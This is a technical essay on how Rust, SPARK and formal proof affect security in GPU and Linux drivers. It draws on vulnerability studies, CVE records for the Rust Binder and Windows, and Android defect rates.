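This boot code is only a few thousand lines long, but it matters more than a line count suggests. Suppose a customer rents a whole GPU server, gains control of its kernel and tries to leave altered firmware for the next customer. Even a million lines of memory-safe driver code would not stop this attack. The boot code could protect the next customer, because if it checks signatures correctly, the GPU rejects the altered firmware at the next start, however many bugs the driver contains.

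Their small size also makes proof more practical, and AdaCore reports that NVIDIA generally picks smaller codebases for SPARK. Boot code probably changes less often than a driver that keeps gaining features, so engineers have to repeat the proof less often. If NVIDIA has a limited number of SPARK engineers, it makes sense to start with the code that controls what else may run.

But a signature shows only that NVIDIA approved the firmware and that nobody has changed it since. If the GSP's C firmware copied a message into a buffer without checking its length, NVIDIA could sign the firmware without noticing the mistake, and the verified boot code would correctly accept it. An attacker who could send the GSP a message could then use the overflow to run other code in the GSP's memory.

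After the attack, the firmware file is still intact and its signature is still valid. A report based on hashes from start-up also still matches what the customer expects, because those hashes were taken before the attack. A restart may remove the attacker, but someone stealing model weights needs to copy them only once.

Even then, the verified core has some value. After NVIDIA fixes the bug, the boot code can reject the old firmware if it also checks for revoked versions. During the attack, the isolation kernel should confine the attacker to one partition, but it cannot protect data that the partition is allowed to read, which may include the customer's weights.

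On servers without confidential computing, a thief who exploits the kernel driver, as Quarkslab did, may not need to attack the firmware, and the boot code would still work as intended.

The small verified core therefore matters most against attackers who want to survive a restart or make a compromised GPU look genuine. An attacker who wants to steal weights once is more likely to target the kernel driver, the vGPU manager or the GSP's message handling, which in production are still mostly written in C or C++. NVIDIA would probably improve security more by extending SPARK to the code that handles messages from virtual machines than by proving more about boot code that already has no run-time errors.

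## How many known driver vulnerabilities Rust would have prevented

Li, Narayanan and colleagues at the University of Utah tried to estimate what share of Linux driver vulnerabilities would disappear if developers rewrote the C drivers in Rust. They collected 240 driver vulnerabilities from the CVE database for 2020 to 2024 and judged whether each would have existed in a Rust version. At least two people analysed each one.

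The study concluded that Rust alone would have prevented 82 of the 240 vulnerabilities (34%). Another 113 (47%) would have been prevented only if the programmer had also followed certain practices, such as checking an index before using it. The other 45 (19%) would have remained.

| Kind of bug | Rust alone prevents | Needs careful programming too | Remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0 | 44 | 1 | 45 |
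| Race condition | 41 | 0 | 1 | 42 |
| Reference-counting error | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Logic error | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Use-after-free | 15 | 7 | 0 | 22 |
| Null pointer | 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Unchecked return value | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Memory leak | 6 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Disclosure of uninitialised memory | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Error code mistaken for a pointer | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Missing permission check | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
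| Integer overflow or division by zero | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Missing or misplaced step in dealing with the kernel | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Endless loop | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong type conversion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sleeping when the kernel forbids it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 82 | 113 | 45 | 240 |

The paper lists a total of 8 disclosures, but its columns add up to 9. Its text also gives the wrong totals for the three broad classes of bug. The table has 120 safety violations, 72 violations of the kernel's protocols and 48 semantic errors, but the text gives 113, 82 and 45, which are the numbers in the table's bottom row.

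The five disclosures that Rust would not have prevented involve uninitialised padding, the same problem that Nova's developers had to fix in the structures the driver shares with the GSP.

### Why 44 of 45 buffer overflows need extra care

CVE-2021-43389 is a typical buffer overflow. A driver for ISDN telephone cards used a controller number as an array index without checking that it was in range. A Rust programmer could write the same lookup in two ways:

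```rust
let entry = controllers[number - 1];                      // panics
let entry = controllers.get(number - 1).ok_or(EINVAL)?;   // returns an error
```

The first line looks more like the C code, and if `number` is too large, it panics instead of reading past the array. Li and colleagues put this bug in the middle group because a panic can still cause an outage. Even the second line panics if `number` is 0, because array indexes in Rust cannot be negative and the subtraction overflows, so the programmer has to check for that too.

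A few of the 44 might have caused something worse than a panic in Rust. AMD's display driver eventually passed the wrong length to the copying function `memcpy`. If a Rust driver passed that length to an unsafe copying function, it would corrupt memory as the C driver did. To prevent this, the developers would have to redesign the interface to pass slices instead of separate lengths. The one overflow Rust could not have prevented at all is CVE-2023-6238, where the device itself wrote past the end of the buffer.

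### Stealing data or crashing the machine

A panic protects data but causes an outage, so the study's totals have different implications for data theft than for attacks meant to take a service offline.

For 81 of the bugs in the middle group (the buffer overflows, null pointers, arithmetic errors, mistaken error codes and seven of the use-after-free bugs), a carelessly written Rust driver would typically panic. Preventing the other 32 depends on correct clean-up code and reference counting. Developers write much of this code once, in the kernel crate, so a correct version there protects many drivers.

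Some bugs also matter to only one attacker. A data thief normally gains nothing from a null pointer, a memory leak, an unchecked return value, an endless loop, a deadlock or a forbidden sleep. Someone who wants a crash has no use for a disclosure or a missing permission check. Leaving those out gives this rough count:

| | Attacker who wants data | Attacker who wants a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Useful bugs in the C drivers | 191 | 224 |
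| Rust removes | 61 | 78 |
| Rust turns into a panic | 64 (attack fails) | 81 (attack succeeds) |
| Depends on clean-up code and reference counts | 25 | 32 |
| Remains | 41 | 33 |
| Blocked without special care | 125 (65%) | 78 (35%) |
| Blocked with careful programming | 150 (79%) | 191 (85%) |

Ordinary Rust code would prevent nearly twice as large a share of the bugs that could enable theft as of those that could cause crashes. Careful programming would more than double the protection against crashes but add much less against theft. Of the 41 theft-related bugs that would remain, 31 are logic errors or missing permission checks.

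These are estimates, because bugs of the same kind can have different effects. A null pointer dereference, for example, usually just causes a crash, but Quarkslab's attack on NVIDIA's driver began with one.

### Unsafe lines in three Rust drivers

Li and colleagues also counted unsafe code in the three most complete Rust drivers of the time. These were the Asahi driver, a driver for NVMe storage, and Binder, which passes messages between programs on Android. Each had its own copy of the kernel crate:

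| Driver | Lines in driver | Unsafe | Lines in kernel crate | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asahi | 15,069 | 114 (0.76%) | 9,428 | 915 (9.71%) |
| Binder | 4,263 | 145 (3.4%) | 9,116 | 884 (9.7%) |
| NVMe | 1,758 | 27 (1.54%) | 7,179 | 659 (9.18%) |

The Asahi driver's share of unsafe lines is low partly because thousands of its lines only describe the firmware's data structures. Most of the unsafe lines call unsafe functions in the kernel crate (42), convert pointers (24) or declare that a type is safe to use across threads (20). Only three call C functions directly.

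The safe lines can contain serious bugs too. Li and colleagues show one in the Asahi driver, in the calculation of a buffer size:

```rust
// Before
let tilemap_size = (4 * rgn_size * mtiles * layers) as usize;
// After
let tilemap_size = (4 * rgn_size * mtiles) as usize * layers as usize;
```

The old version multiplies everything as 32-bit numbers and converts only the result to 64 bits, by which point it may already have overflowed. If the first three factors multiply to 16,777,216 and there are 256 layers, the product is 2^32, one more than the largest unsigned 32-bit number. In C, unsigned arithmetic would wrap around to 0, and the driver might allocate far too small a buffer. In Linux's Rust code, the overflow check causes a panic.

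The new version does the last multiplication in 64 bits. According to Li and colleagues, the product of the first three factors can also overflow. If so, the fix is incomplete, because the driver still multiplies those factors in 32 bits.

### Two bugs in NVIDIA's kernel modules

The two bugs Quarkslab found in NVIDIA's open kernel modules are a small test of these categories on GPU code. Both became public after the Utah study.

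In the first, CVE-2025-23300, the driver dereferenced a null pointer when a program asked it to map memory that belongs to no GPU. The pointer is a field in the driver's record of each piece of memory, and it normally points to the GPU that the memory belongs to. NVIDIA's fix skips the steps that need a GPU for such memory.

In Rust, the natural type for this field is `Option`, which forces the programmer to decide what happens when there is no GPU:

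```rust
let gpu = memory.gpu.as_ref().ok_or(EINVAL)?;   // returns an error
let gpu = memory.gpu.as_ref().unwrap();         // panics
```

Both lines compile, but idiomatic Rust would use the first, or skip the GPU steps as NVIDIA now does. The bug therefore belongs in the middle group, along with all 17 null-pointer bugs in the study.

The second, CVE-2025-23280, is a use-after-free that results from this crash. During some operations, the driver keeps a record of the current thread in a global tree. `threadStateInit` adds the record and `threadStateFree` removes it. The record is on the thread's stack, so if the thread crashes between the two calls, the tree still points to a stack that the kernel has freed.

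Idiomatic Rust would have prevented this bug. Safe Rust would not let a global tree hold a reference to a local variable, because the variable might go out of scope before the tree does. The usual solution is to store the record on the heap and have the tree own it. After a crash, an outdated record would stay in the tree, but its memory would still be valid.

A programmer could use unsafe code to keep the record on the stack, perhaps for speed. The programmer would claim in the safety comment that the record's clean-up code always removes it from the tree before the stack disappears. That is false in Linux, because the kernel does not run the clean-up code when it kills a thread after a Rust panic. The `unwrap` above could then trigger the use-after-free, just as the null pointer did in C.

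Even the heap version might not keep the GPU available. In Quarkslab's test, the crashed thread still held locks, so most later calls to the driver hung. A Rust panic could also leave locks held.

### An experiment with one of the bugs

Li and colleagues classified the bugs by reading them, without rewriting the drivers. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes a rewrite of the vulnerable parser for the descriptions that USB cameras send. Attackers had used a flaw in it, CVE-2024-53104, to unlock phones. The parser first counted the entries to work out how much memory it needed, then wrote them. It could write more entries than it had counted, which took it past the end of the buffer.

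Klaus and colleagues at the company Runtime Verification translated the parser into safe Rust. They gave both versions the same inputs 54,019 times and got matching results after correcting one mistake in the translation. They then put the old flaw back into both. On the same input, the C version wrote outside its buffer and the Rust version panicked, as the Utah classification would predict.

The translation also reproduced a mistake in the original. Both versions calculated the size of a video frame in 32-bit arithmetic, and for some inputs the result was far too small or zero. The error did not cause a bad memory access in Linux.

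### Race conditions and an uneven sample

The study's estimate is probably most optimistic for race conditions, where it credits Rust with preventing 41 of 42. Rust prevents data races, but a driver that always locks its data correctly can still have a race condition if another thread changes the data between two uses of the lock. *XRust* (Xu, Ze and colleagues, 2026) reports a bug of this kind in rnull, a Rust driver for a simulated disk. One function took the lock, checked that the disk was off and released the lock, then took it again to change the block size. Another thread could turn the disk on in between.

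Xu and colleagues also translated C sensor drivers with races of this kind into Rust, and the races remained. If a third of the study's 41 races were similar, Rust by itself would prevent about 68 bugs instead of 82.

They found no such races in the Rust GPU drivers, but that is weak evidence. Of the 1,735 pairs of operations they identified for testing, 1,650 came from Binder and only 30 came from Nova and Tyr, because the GPU drivers don't do much yet.

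The choice of vulnerabilities is another problem. CVE counts depend heavily on who is looking and what they report. Driver CVEs rose from 15 in 2015 to 267 in 2017, while driver code grew by less than a third. The sample covers drivers of all kinds, so GPU drivers could have a different mix of bugs. One of the paper's examples of a logic error is in a file system, not a driver.

A later study by the Utah group, *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), examined a broader sample of 439 vulnerabilities in Linux and FreeBSD. The sample included 100 randomly chosen Linux CVEs from 2025 because the kernel's developers had begun assigning CVE numbers themselves and were assigning them to a much wider range of flaws.

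CHERI is a processor extension that stores each pointer with the limits of the memory it points to and checks those limits on every access. The researchers estimated that CHERI would block 70% of the older driver vulnerabilities but only 61% of the broader set. Rust prevents many of the same errors as CHERI, so its share might fall too, but the researchers compared the two only on the driver set.

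Rust would have prevented an estimated 84% of the vulnerabilities in that set. This figure must include the middle group, since Rust alone prevented only about a third. CHERI's advantage is that C drivers often need only a few changed lines, although servers would need new processors. Its 70% also depends on cancelling pointers to freed memory, which the CHERI version of the FreeBSD kernel cannot do yet. Without cancellation, CHERI would block 38%. Even with cancellation, pointers to a thread's stack stay valid, so CHERI would probably not have stopped NVIDIA's second bug.

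Slashdot's *Rust Will Help Linux Succeed and Makes Coding Fun, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* (2026) quotes the senior kernel maintainer as saying that Rust would have caught about 80% of the CVEs he has seen in 25 years. His figure covers the whole kernel. He knows these bugs unusually well, but the figure is his judgment, not a count, like NVIDIA's 70% figure for SPARK. It is close to the Utah total only if careful programming is included.

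Kroah-Hartman wants the compiler to enforce some of that care. It's FOSS describes his proposal for an `Untrusted<T>` type, developed with the kernel contributor Benno Lossin. The type would mark data from applications and hardware, and a driver would have to pass that data through a validation step before using it. A programmer could still write the wrong check but could no longer forget to write one, and reviewers would know where to look. This could help prevent many of the buffer overflows in the study.

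### Bugs that a rewrite adds

The Utah figures count only the bugs that Rust would remove. A new driver also has new bugs, and Li and colleagues expected many future vulnerabilities to come from unsafe Rust. Some weaknesses in the kernel crate were already public. *Asterinas* (2025), a paper on an operating system written in Rust, notes that safe Rust code can "forget" an object, so its clean-up code never runs. In Linux, forgetting the object that represents a held lock can lead to a use-after-free.

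*Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) used AI agents to look for more such weaknesses. The system found 15 in the kernel crate and a supporting library in an hour and 45 minutes. In 11 cases, driver code could cause undefined behaviour through an interface marked as safe, and the kernel's memory-error detector confirmed eight of them. In the other four, a programmer could follow the documented rules for an unsafe function and still cause undefined behaviour.

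None of the 15 bugs is known to be exploitable. Each occurs only if a driver uses the interface in a particular way, and the researchers have not shown that an ordinary program could trigger any of them. The 15 came from a single run, and repeated runs on another library each found different bugs, so there are probably more.

The kernel crate would have to be much worse than this to cancel out the benefit of preventing at least 82 vulnerabilities. Still, these findings don't establish how many exploitable bugs a complete rewrite would introduce. Determining that requires a track record from Rust drivers in real use.

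### Proving a Rust driver correct

Formal proof could address some of the 45 bugs that Rust leaves in place. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Veld*, another project of the Utah group, used Verus to prove that parts of Linux drivers written in Rust do what their specifications require. Programmers write contracts much like SPARK's, with `requires` for preconditions and `ensures` for postconditions. In shortened form, the contract for registering a device looks like this:

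```rust
fn register(&mut self, kernel: &mut KernelState) -> (ret: bool)
    requires !kernel.registered(old(self).major, ...)
    ensures  ret ==> kernel.registered(self.major, ...)
```

The driver may register a device number only if the number is free, and the number must be registered if the function returns success. Verus checks such conditions with Z3, one of the solvers that GNATprove uses. Verus can also check code that uses raw pointers by requiring a permission for each access. These permissions exist only in the proof and follow Rust's ownership rules.

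A driver interacts with the kernel and the hardware, so Chen and colleagues had to model all three, as separate machines that can each take a step at any time. For example, while the driver is working, the kernel might switch off a processor or the hardware might change a register. The proof has to cover every allowed order of steps, so it can catch some of the protocol and logic errors that the Rust compiler misses.

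By 2024, the group had verified parts of two drivers. One gives programs access to special registers in Intel processors, and the other is for virtual devices. Verus checked the first in less than a minute, and the researchers measured no slowdown compared with the C version. The proofs hold only if the kernel's C code and memory allocator work correctly and the description of the kernel's behaviour is correct.

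A GPU driver would be much harder to verify. Chen and colleagues modelled only a small subset of Intel's registers because a full model was too difficult, and a GPU also runs closed firmware whose behaviour outsiders would have to guess. The proofs can also be longer than the program. *Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a verified operating system kernel in Rust, has 3.32 lines of proof for every line of code. At that rate, the Asahi driver's 21,000 lines would need about 70,000 lines of proof.

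Starting with the code that reads untrusted input is more practical. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) reports a proof that the part of Binder that interprets objects sent by applications never panics, whatever bytes it receives, and always returns either a valid object or an error. Neither attacker can therefore make this code panic by sending a malformed object. AI tools helped write the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

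The proof does not cover the rest of the driver, including the code that copies whole messages. Klaus and colleagues also had to replace a C-style union with a 40-byte array because one of their tools did not support unions. Compile-time checks ensure that the array has the same layout as the union.

Klaus lists Nova's firmware parsers among the most valuable next targets. They use the same kind of union, so the method should work on them too. A proof would give them roughly the guarantee NVIDIA reports for its most critical SPARK firmware, which is that no input can cause a run-time error.

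## Defect records of Rust code already in use

No Rust GPU driver has been widely used yet, so there is no record of the defects attackers and researchers find in one. Other Rust code has been in use long enough to have such a record, including millions of lines in Google's Android, a Rust version of Android's Binder driver in Linux, and a part of the Windows graphics system that Microsoft rewrote in Rust.

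### One near miss in five million lines

Android had roughly 5 million lines of Rust by November 2025, and Google knew of one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) therefore estimates 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++ code. It describes the difference as more than 1,000-fold, though the two figures differ by a factor of about 5,000.

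The one bug, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust code in CrabbyAVIF, a parser for AVIF images. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity of 8.1 out of 10 and possible remote code execution. Google fixed the bug before any public release. An attacker could not have exploited it on most Android devices anyway, because Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, puts guard pages around large blocks of memory. Any access to a guard page crashes the program. Scudo protects only user-space programs, so a kernel driver with the same mistake could not rely on it.

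A rate estimated from a single bug is very imprecise. If such bugs occur independently, one in 5 million lines gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.005 to 1.1 bugs per million lines. Even the upper end is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

The bigger problem is that Vander Stoep does not explain how Google counted the C and C++ vulnerabilities or over what period, so the figures for the two groups may not be comparable. Researchers have also had more years to search the older C and C++ code. But even if they had found every vulnerability in that code and only one in a hundred of those in the Rust code, the difference would still be 50-fold.

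About 4% of Android's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Google has found one, so even unsafe Rust in Android seems much safer than C. Vander Stoep suggests this is because most of Rust's checks still apply inside an unsafe block, reviewers examine these blocks more closely, and developers wrap them in small interfaces that are easier to reason about.

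Memory-safety bugs fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, down from more than 70% in the first years of Google's data, which starts in 2019. The data covers code from Google and outside projects, written in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust.

The number of memory-safety bugs in Android also fell, so their share didn't shrink only because other kinds of bug became more common. OffSeq's *Rust Adoption Drives Android Memory Safety Bugs Below 20% for First Time*, a secondhand summary, gives 223 in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. Rust probably doesn't explain the whole decline, since Google also relied on protections such as Scudo.

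Google also found that developers had to undo medium and large changes after merging them about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review.

For these figures, Google compared changes of similar size from the same years, all by its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. This comparison is fairer than the one of vulnerability rates because old C++ bugs do not affect it. It also covers all kinds of mistakes, not just memory errors. It could still favor Rust if developers use Rust mainly for new components, which are easier to change without breaking something else.

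### A false safety comment in Binder

On 16 December 2025, the Linux kernel's CVE team assigned its first CVE to Rust code. The bug was in the Rust version of Binder, in Linux 6.18.

A program can ask Binder to notify it when another program dies. Binder keeps these requests in linked lists, where each item points to the one before it and the one after it. To remove an item, the driver makes its two neighbours point to each other. If two threads do this to the same part of a list at the same time, the pointers can end up wrong. The function for removing an item is therefore unsafe, and the programmer had to justify the call. With the comment shortened, it looked like this:

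```rust
// SAFETY: the request is in this list or in no list at all.
unsafe { node_inner.death_list.remove(self) };
```

MITRE's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) explains how this went wrong:

1. One thread was cleaning up. It took the lock, moved all the requests to a temporary list on its own stack and released the lock.
2. It then went through the temporary list without the lock.
3. Meanwhile, a second thread removed one of those requests as if it were still in the original list.
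4. Both threads changed the same pointers at once and corrupted them.

The safety comment became false as soon as the first thread moved the requests to a third place that the comment did not allow for. The code that moved them was outside the unsafe block, so a reviewer who read only that block would have missed the mistake. The fix takes the requests directly off the original list.

Kroah-Hartman wrote that the bug "just causes a crash" and that attackers could not exploit the corrupted memory. However, OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) rates it 7.8 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality as well as availability, while Red Hat's *Bug 2422751 (CVE-2025-68260)* (2025) rates it medium. Kroah-Hartman did not explain his assessment, and attackers have exploited corrupted list pointers in other kernel bugs, so his assessment may be a little too optimistic.

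He also noted that the team had issued 159 CVEs for C code on the same day. This comparison does not favour Rust once one accounts for how little Rust code the kernel contains. He later guessed, posting as gregkh (2025) in *CVEs for experimental (rust) code ?*, that Rust had received so few CVEs because people had not been using much of it. The CVE team does not exclude experimental code, according to an answer in the same LWN discussion.

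### Seven CVEs in the Rust Binder

At least six more CVEs for the Rust Binder followed by the end of July 2026:

| CVE | Published | Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68260 | 16 December 2025 | Two threads could change a linked list at once | Memory corruption and a crash |
| CVE-2026-23194 | 14 February 2026 | The driver confused an empty array with another kind of entry | A check stopped a bad write, and the program got an error |
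| CVE-2026-23400 | 29 March 2026 | The driver held a lock during a call that should run without it | Probably a deadlock |
| CVE-2026-43433 | 8 May 2026 | The driver read a value back from another program's memory | Possible privilege escalation, but only with another Binder bug |
| CVE-2026-43434 | 8 May 2026 | The driver did not check that a memory area still belonged to Binder | A program could write to memory meant to be read-only |
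| CVE-2026-64466 | 25 July 2026 | The driver kept a listener after its target was gone | Possible memory leak |
| CVE-2026-64467 | 25 July 2026 | On 32-bit kernels, the driver read 8-byte entries in 4-byte steps | A reference count that was too low |

In the February bug, a bounds check worked as intended. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23194* explains that the driver used a length of 0 to mark one kind of entry, but 0 is also the correct length for an empty array. If an empty array was at the end of a buffer, the driver tried to write 8 bytes past the end. The check blocked the write, and the program received an ordinary error, without a panic. Binder's developers had copied this use of 0 from the C driver. They replaced it with a Rust enum, a type that gives each case its own name.

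The two bugs from May are more worrying in combination. When a program sends a message, Binder copies a list of offsets into the receiver's memory and then reads them back from there. The receiver normally cannot write to that memory, but if it could, it might change an offset before Binder read it. According to GCVE's *GHSA-9ccw-3qr7-6wpp* (2026), the receiver could then in the worst case gain the sender's privileges, but only with another Binder bug.

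CVE-2026-43434 looks like such a bug. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-43434* (2026) describes how a program could replace one memory area with another at the same address, causing Binder to put its pages into an area the program could write to. Neither mistake breaks Rust's ownership rules, because the memory belonged to programs outside the driver. SPARK's `Async_Writers` property is meant for memory like this.

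The other three bugs are less dramatic. NVD's *CVE-2026-23400* (2026) describes the locking error. The leak in OSV's *CVE-2026-64466* (2026) comes from objects that hold references to each other and so are never freed, the danger a kernel developer had warned Asahi Lina about. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-64467* (2026) notes that the wrong step size is harmless on 64-bit kernels, which practically every GPU server runs.

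The Utah researchers counted 4,263 lines in an earlier version of the Rust Binder. Seven CVEs in 4,263 lines is about 1,640 per million, which is more than Google's figure for C and C++. But Google's figure covers only memory-safety vulnerabilities, whereas the kernel's CVE team assigns CVEs to a much wider range of flaws. The driver has probably also grown since the count.

Only the December bug clearly corrupted kernel memory. Counting it alone gives a rate of about 230 bugs per million lines, but with one bug in so little code, the true rate could be anywhere from 6 to 1,300. This estimate doesn't show whether the Rust Binder is safer than typical C code.

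The Rust Binder driver had a vulnerability in its first official release, which suggests that Android's very low rate does not apply to kernel drivers. The driver and its copy of the kernel crate had 13,379 lines in the Utah count. At Android's rate of 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, the chance of finding even one in that code would be about 1 in 370, or 1 in 185 if the code has since doubled in size. Much of Android's Rust code probably does simpler work, with fewer locks and shared lists.

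### The C Binder on the same days

A better comparison is with the C version of Binder, which is still in Linux and does the same job. On 14 February and 25 July 2026, the CVE team published entries for both versions, three for each. All three for the C version were use-after-free bugs.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64468* (2026) describes one of them. While holding a lock, the driver looked up the process that was to receive a message, then released the lock. If the process died at that moment, the driver used a lock inside memory the kernel had already freed. A counted reference, the usual Rust type for a shared process, would have prevented this. A similar race between a message and a dying process caused the bug in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64469* (2026). In GCVE's *CVE-2026-23184* (2026), the driver used a message after the receiver might already have consumed it.

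The three Rust bugs from those days were the failed write, the leak and the 32-bit counting error. None is as attractive to an attacker as a use-after-free in the kernel. Six bugs from two days are a small sample, and the developers of the Rust version could learn from years of bugs in the C version. Still, both versions do the same work and the same team assigns their CVEs, so comparing them is more informative than comparing all Rust code with all C code.

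### A failed check that crashed Windows

In January 2025, the security company Check Point found a flaw in the Windows kernel that let any logged-in user crash the machine. The flaw was in `win32kbase_rs.sys`, a part of the graphics system that Microsoft had rewritten in Rust to improve security. Check Point says it is probably the first publicly disclosed bug in a Rust part of the Windows kernel.

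Check Point Research's *Denial of Fuzzing* (2025) describes a crash that researchers found while looking for bugs elsewhere. They were fuzzing metafiles, which are image files made up of drawing commands, and had started with 16 sample files. The test computer crashed after about a week and again in later runs. The researchers then sent every test file to a second computer so that the crash would not destroy the evidence. In that setup, it took about 380,000 altered files to trigger the crash.

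The file that triggers the crash draws a curve with a very wide pen, and it declares 4 points but contains 17. Windows widens the curve into an outline and passes it to the Rust code, which converts it into a region of the screen. During the conversion, an index goes past the end of an array. Rust's bounds check fails, the code panics and Windows shows a blue screen. A short script run from an account with few privileges was enough to cause the crash.

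Microsoft rated the flaw moderate and did not consider it urgent. Its security team replied that the code had correctly caught the bad access and that the crash happened "as expected". Check Point objected that a failed check should not crash the whole system. Microsoft shipped a fix in a preview update on 28 May 2025, but a setting kept it switched off at first. The researchers could not confirm that it was active until after the July update.

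Check Point's objection matters more on a shared GPU server, where one customer could interrupt everyone else's work by crashing the host. Windows Server does not include this component, but a Rust GPU driver could fail in the same way.

Check Point Research's *Drawn to Danger* (2025) reports three more flaws from the same fuzzing campaign, in Windows graphics code presumably written in C or C++. One is critical and may let a remote attacker run code, and another can disclose sensitive data. The researchers used the same kind of malformed file throughout, but only the Rust component was certain to do nothing worse than crash.

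### AI bug-finding and the CVE counts

Any count from 2026 also depends on how much people used AI to search the code. Developers fixed around 500 CVEs per release from Linux 6.9 to 6.19, according to a graph by Kroah-Hartman. The number then rose to between 1,000 and 1,200 for Linux 7.0, and to between 1,500 and 2,000 for 7.2. TechSpot (2026) gives the lower figures and Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) the higher ones. Both attribute the rise mainly to AI tools.

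The code has probably not become several times worse. In replies about the graph, Kroah-Hartman said that more CVEs originate in Linux 5.15, from 2021, than in any other release. In May, *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* quoted him as seeing no real increase in bug fixes. According to TechSpot, most of the CVEs are minor or affect obsolete code.

Nearly all of the increase must be in C, because nearly all of the kernel is written in C. Neither outlet breaks the numbers down by language, so it is unclear whether AI has raised the count per line more for C or for Rust. Four of the seven Rust Binder CVEs date from May or later, but the records do not show whether AI found them. AI agents can find mistakes in Rust too, as Momeu and Sen showed with the kernel crate.

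The surge makes it harder to compare 2026 counts with older ones, including Google's historical figure for C and C++. AI reviewers now check many Rust graphics patches before they enter the kernel, while the older C drivers had years to accumulate bugs before such tools existed. If Nova has fewer bugs than Nouveau, some of the difference may come from AI review rather than Rust.

Maintainers have also reacted by deleting old code, including the subsystem for ISDN telephone cards. One of the buffer overflows in the Utah study was in an ISDN driver, so deletion can remove such bugs without a rewrite. Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, reports that Linux 7.4 comes with a revised guide to reporting bugs, which covers those found with AI.

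### What carries over to GPU drivers

GPU drivers differ from the rest of Android's Rust code mainly because they constantly exchange data with a device that is not bound by Rust's rules. Their share of unsafe code is similar. In the Utah count, 4.2% of the lines in the Asahi driver and its copy of the kernel crate were unsafe, compared with 4% for Android.

Three bugs fixed in C GPU drivers give an idea of what a Rust driver would gain. Two were in Nouveau, in code that sends messages to NVIDIA's GSP firmware, a job Nova also has to do. The third was in Panthor, the driver that Tyr is meant to replace.

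Rust would have prevented the first at compile time. A long message has to go to the GSP in several fragments. vuln.today describes how Nouveau passed the container holding the message to a function that sent the first fragment and then freed the container. The driver went on to read the remaining fragments from freed memory. In Rust, the natural version of this code would not compile:

```rust
send_first(container)?;    // takes ownership and frees the container
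send_rest(&container)?;    // rejected: `container` has moved
```

Rust would have stopped the write that C allowed in the Panthor bug. The driver copies each section of the firmware file into allocated memory. It calculated the length of the data from two numbers in the file but never checked that length against the size of the memory, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-74452* (2026). A crafted file could make the driver write past the end of the memory. An attacker would normally need administrator rights to replace the firmware file, so the bug is less serious than its score of 7.8 suggests.

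Rust would not have prevented the third bug. OffSeq's *CVE-2024-58018* describes how Nouveau hung the GSP by miscounting the free space in the message queue they share. Suppose the queue has ten pages, numbered 0 to 9, and the driver is about to write to page 6 while the GSP is still reading a message on page 8. At most, pages 6 and 7 are free. But Nouveau treated every page from 6 to the end of the queue as free, so a long message could overwrite page 8 while the GSP was reading it.

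All of those writes were inside the queue, so a Rust bounds check would have passed, and the arithmetic would pass a silver-level SPARK proof. To catch the mistake, an engineer would have to write a contract that defines which pages belong to the driver at any moment. In a related case from Nova's fix log, the driver accessed its message queues in the wrong order.

These three bugs aren't a representative sample, so they can't be used to calculate a percentage, but they suggest that Android's figures overstate how much Rust can help in the part of a GPU driver that communicates with firmware. The code that handles requests from applications is more like Binder, which also parses messages from untrusted programs and has to handle programs that exit unexpectedly.

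Rust's advantage in review time at Google grew sharply between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep speculates that this was because the Android team had become better at Rust. A vendor whose engineers are new to Rust might have to wait a few years for similar results.

A short list of CVEs for Nova or Tyr would mean little until people run applications on these drivers. The Rust Binder received most of its CVEs after it entered the mainline Linux kernel, and a GPU driver will probably follow the same pattern.

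### Why a clean record would prove little for SPARK firmware

AdaCore's accounts of NVIDIA's firmware include no defect rate to compare with Google's. Even a record of no defects would be weak evidence, because the most critical components are so small.

If nobody has found a vulnerability in a body of code, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly three divided by the number of lines. For 5,000 lines of boot code with no known vulnerabilities, the limit is about 600 per million lines, not far below Google's figure for C and C++. NVIDIA would need about 3 million lines of SPARK without a vulnerability to show that the rate is below one per million. The calculation assumes that people would have found any vulnerabilities that existed, which is doubtful for closed firmware.

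A proof does not have this problem, because it covers every permitted input, however small the program. Field data would be more useful for checking the assumptions behind the proofs. If NVIDIA published every bug it has found in its SPARK firmware, with the cause of each, such as a wrong contract, a faulty C function or a hardware error, other teams could learn which assumptions fail in practice.
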